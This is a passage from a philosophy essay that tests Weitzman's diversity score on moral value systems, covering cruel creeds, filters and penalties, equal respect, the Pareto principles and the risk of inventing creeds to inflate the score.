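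Heyd describes an objection from the political theorist Brian Barry that a more diverse world has no extra value as such, because we always have to ask for whom it is richer. One answer, from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, is that a neighbouring culture helps people see the limits of their own even if they would never join it. This is a good reason to want V5 nearby, but it doesn't apply to a settlement that nobody else will ever hear from. Having V5 there could add only the impersonal kind of value that Livermore defends.

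### A cruel creed with a high score

Suppose a questionnaire adds ten questions to the six about the order of the four goods. One asks whether people may torture prisoners for entertainment, another whether the strong may enslave the weak, and the rest are similar. Holders of all five systems answer no to all ten, so the earlier scores don't change. Holders of a sixth system rank the goods as in V1 but answer yes to all ten, which puts their system 10 units from V1 and 16 from V5.

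Adding this creed to Future B raises the score from 4 to 16, while restoring V5 instead would raise it only to 10. The cruel creed adds more because everyone else agrees it is wrong.

We could leave the creed off the list, subtract something for its cruelty, or limit how much diversity counts. The table shows the results without a starting value.

| Method | Future A | Future A with the cruel creed | Future B | Future B with the cruel creed |
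|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman score alone | 6 | 22 | 4 | 16 |
| Creed left off the list | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 points subtracted for cruelty | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Credit for diversity capped at 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

#### Leaving it off the list

Livermore counts variety only among positive experiences, and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. If every unusual experience counted, a world could become better when someone's good but ordinary life turned into a strange and miserable one. Critics of a similar theory about single lives called this kind of asymmetry ad hoc. Livermore replies that well-being and suffering are very different, and that treating them alike would need a justification too.

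Others are less sure how variety affects the badness of suffering, but don't count it as a benefit. Baum and Owe imagine that the capsule must hold three people in excruciating pain, and tentatively prefer that all three have the same type of pain. Forethought leans weakly towards the view that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, but allows a version of its view in which variety makes no difference to how bad suffering is.

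Filtering experiences is easier than filtering value systems, because a person in pain can usually tell us that the pain is bad. Whether a value system is acceptable depends on the values of whoever is judging, and those values may be on the list being filtered. Suppose a holder of V1 applies the filter and rejects any system that puts knowledge first. Future A then keeps one system and Future B keeps four. If a holder of V5 instead rejects any system that puts tradition below welfare, Future A keeps only V5 and Future B keeps nothing. With a starting value of 6, Future A scores 6 under either filter, while Future B scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second.

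Past attempts to draw this line are not reassuring. John Locke, who argued for religious toleration in 1689, refused to extend it to atheists. Raz wanted options to be worthwhile as well as distinct. He tried to define worthwhile options by human virtues, which vary less between cultures than values do, but Heyd objects that Raz never says how wide the range should be.

We could try to avoid choosing a judge by excluding only creeds that the holders of every other system condemn. That would remove the cruel creed, but it would also remove the first abolitionist creed in a society of slaveholders. And if the cruel creed split into two sects that didn't condemn each other, both would stay on the list.

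Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a similar charge, that Forethought's map of possible experiences is calibrated to its makers' own moral intuitions. Forethought openly accepts this and says that considered moral judgments should determine which variety is worth having. The charge is correct, and it applies to any filter for value systems. It matters less here than it did for the choice of distance, because calling one future better than another is already a moral judgment. A filter that removes only creeds that permit atrocities also relies on much less of its author's morality than one that removes every creed the author thinks is wrong. But it would be a mistake to present a filtered score as a plain measurement of diversity.

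#### Subtracting something for cruelty

Weitzman allows a separate term for direct benefits, like the one for direct utility in the Noah's Ark rule. This term could be negative for a cruel creed and more negative for a worse one, instead of a filter that either admits a creed or excludes it.

The penalty is hard to set. With a penalty of 14 points, adding the cruel creed improves Future A and makes Future B worse, because it adds 16 points of diversity to Future A but only 12 to Future B. It is hard to believe that the same cruelty is worth having in one of these futures and not in the other. With a penalty of more than 16 points, the creed would make both futures worse. But if the questionnaire had twenty questions about cruelty instead of ten, the creed would add 26 points to Future A, even though it would be no crueller, only recorded in more detail.

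The harm a creed does also depends on how many people hold it and how much power they have, and Weitzman's score includes neither. A cruel creed can do far more harm if its adherents control an army than if its only adherent is elderly. Estimating direct value would therefore require forecasting population shares and politics, as well as judging each system morally. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, already considered the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in preserving biodiversity. Adding a term for the worth of whole moral outlooks would make the objective much fuzzier.

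#### Limiting what diversity can outweigh

With a cap of 10 points, the cruel creed adds as much to Future B's score as V5 would, whereas without the cap it adds more. A cap limits how much harm added diversity can offset, but it doesn't distinguish good items from bad ones. It also keeps some losses from lowering the score, such as the loss of V5 from a future where all five systems and the cruel creed survive.

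The strictest limit is to use diversity only to break ties, so that no amount of variety could justify any cruelty. But two real futures will almost never be equal in every other respect, so the diversity score would hardly ever affect the decision. Giving diversity a small weight would let it affect more decisions, but a large enough gain in diversity could then outweigh some harm.

The best option is probably to give the diversity score a small weight and also filter out atrocities. The filter removes the worst cases, where even a small weight would be too much, and the small weight limits the damage if the filter misses one.

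### Equal respect

Livermore concedes that valuing diversity can conflict with treating people as equals. In one example, there is only enough lifesaving medicine for a small group with a rare culture or for the same number of people from a large, homogeneous one. Diversity is a reason to save the first group. Now suppose the medicine can save either a village with the only holders of V5 or an equally large village with the only holders of V2. Losing V5 from the full set lowers the diversity score by 6 points, while losing V2 lowers it by 1. If diversity counts for more than breaking ties, it could even lead us to save the V5 village when the V2 village is slightly larger.

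One possible defence is that people who didn't know what their lives would be like might want insurance against having rare experiences, as they might want insurance against being poor. Livermore doubts this, because people with rare experiences can be rich and powerful. Equal respect may therefore be important enough to decide the case of the medicine. Livermore thinks diversity is more likely to prevail when the scarce resource is a fertility treatment, because the choice may have only mild effects on people already alive but large effects on who is born.

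The conflict is milder for value systems in one way, because people can pass on a tradition without having children. A doctor could give both villages an equal chance of treatment while a foundation recorded V5 and taught it elsewhere. But a foundation that wants to keep a tradition alive may also want the children of that tradition's members to stay in it. Heyd observes that Yiddish newspapers served the first generation of Jewish immigrants to America, but that it is unclear whether the papers' survival was in the interest of children who grew up reading English.

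The philosopher Neil Levy imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority, possibly to their benefit. Baum and Owe agree with Levy that losing the culture still seems bad. Levy argued that the value of diversity can't explain this reaction, because losing one culture among many reduces diversity only slightly. Weitzman's score weakens this argument, because losing V5, just one of five systems, removes 6 of the 10 points. But the argument still applies to a culture that closely resembles others, and many people would regret losing that culture too. They must value something besides diversity, such as the culture itself or its history.

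Mosquera emphasizes that preservation can harm individuals, for example when conservationists cull invasive species or reintroduce predators. Pressing children to stay in a tradition they would rather leave is a comparable harm, and a diversity score does not measure it.

### The Pareto principles

The Pareto principles compare worlds by how well off people are. Under the Indifference principle, two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same well-being in both. Under the Ordering principle, one world is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

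Livermore accepts that heteric welfarism violates both the Ordering principle and the Indifference principle. Suppose all holders of V5 freely convert to V4 and become slightly happier, and nobody else is affected. The Ordering principle implies that the world has improved, but the world's diversity score has fallen from 10 to 4. If those 6 points count for more than the small gain in happiness, the world is worse overall. Using diversity only to break ties would satisfy the Ordering principle but still violate the Indifference principle. Livermore keeps modified versions of both principles, which apply when the worlds being compared are equally diverse.

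The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a similar objection to Forethought's view, that moving from a uniform world to a varied one can make someone's life worse without making anyone else's better. Forethought replies that the same is true of any theory on which art, knowledge or nature has value apart from human welfare. That is a good reply to someone who already accepts such values, but a person who thinks only welfare matters can reject them all and treat a diversity score only as a clue to what will make lives go well.

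### Inventing values to raise the score

Livermore's theory doesn't favour old forms of experience over new ones. It gives some reason to create synthetic organisms, conscious machines or substitutes for extinct species, if the risks are not too great. Baum and Owe imagine that their diversity box might teach each person a common language and a second language that nobody else speaks, with some of these second languages being entirely new. A similar box for morality might give each person a value system that nobody else holds.

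This would be easy to exploit. Suppose a questionnaire includes twenty questions on which everyone agrees, such as whether it is a sin to put on the left shoe first. An official whose budget depended on the diversity score could pay one village to give the opposite answer to all twenty. The score would rise by at least 20 points, twice the total for all five systems. A filter for atrocities would not prevent this, because the new creed is harmless.

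Counting only today's value systems would exclude later inventions, but it would also exclude serious new moral movements and encourage people to found odd sects just before the list closed. Heyd cites the anthropologist Peter Wood's distinction between real and "concocted" diversity, which seems right here but is difficult to apply. One test is whether people keep to a creed when doing so requires sacrifice. The paid villagers would probably abandon theirs when the payments stopped. But some sincere traditions might also disappear without subsidies for their schools, so a researcher would need to look at what people gave up for the creed before any money was available.

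Forethought suggests that people who value variety might agree to live in different ways for everyone's benefit. That could work for ways of life, since someone can choose a career because few others have chosen it. But it is much harder to adopt a belief, such as that knowledge matters more than liberty, for the reason that hardly anyone else holds it.

Rewards for diversity could also distort sincere traditions. If a foundation paid the two sister churches according to how distinctive they were, their leaders would have a reason to emphasize the ten questions that divide them and to look for new disagreements. The diversity score would rise, and the two congregations would probably get on worse.
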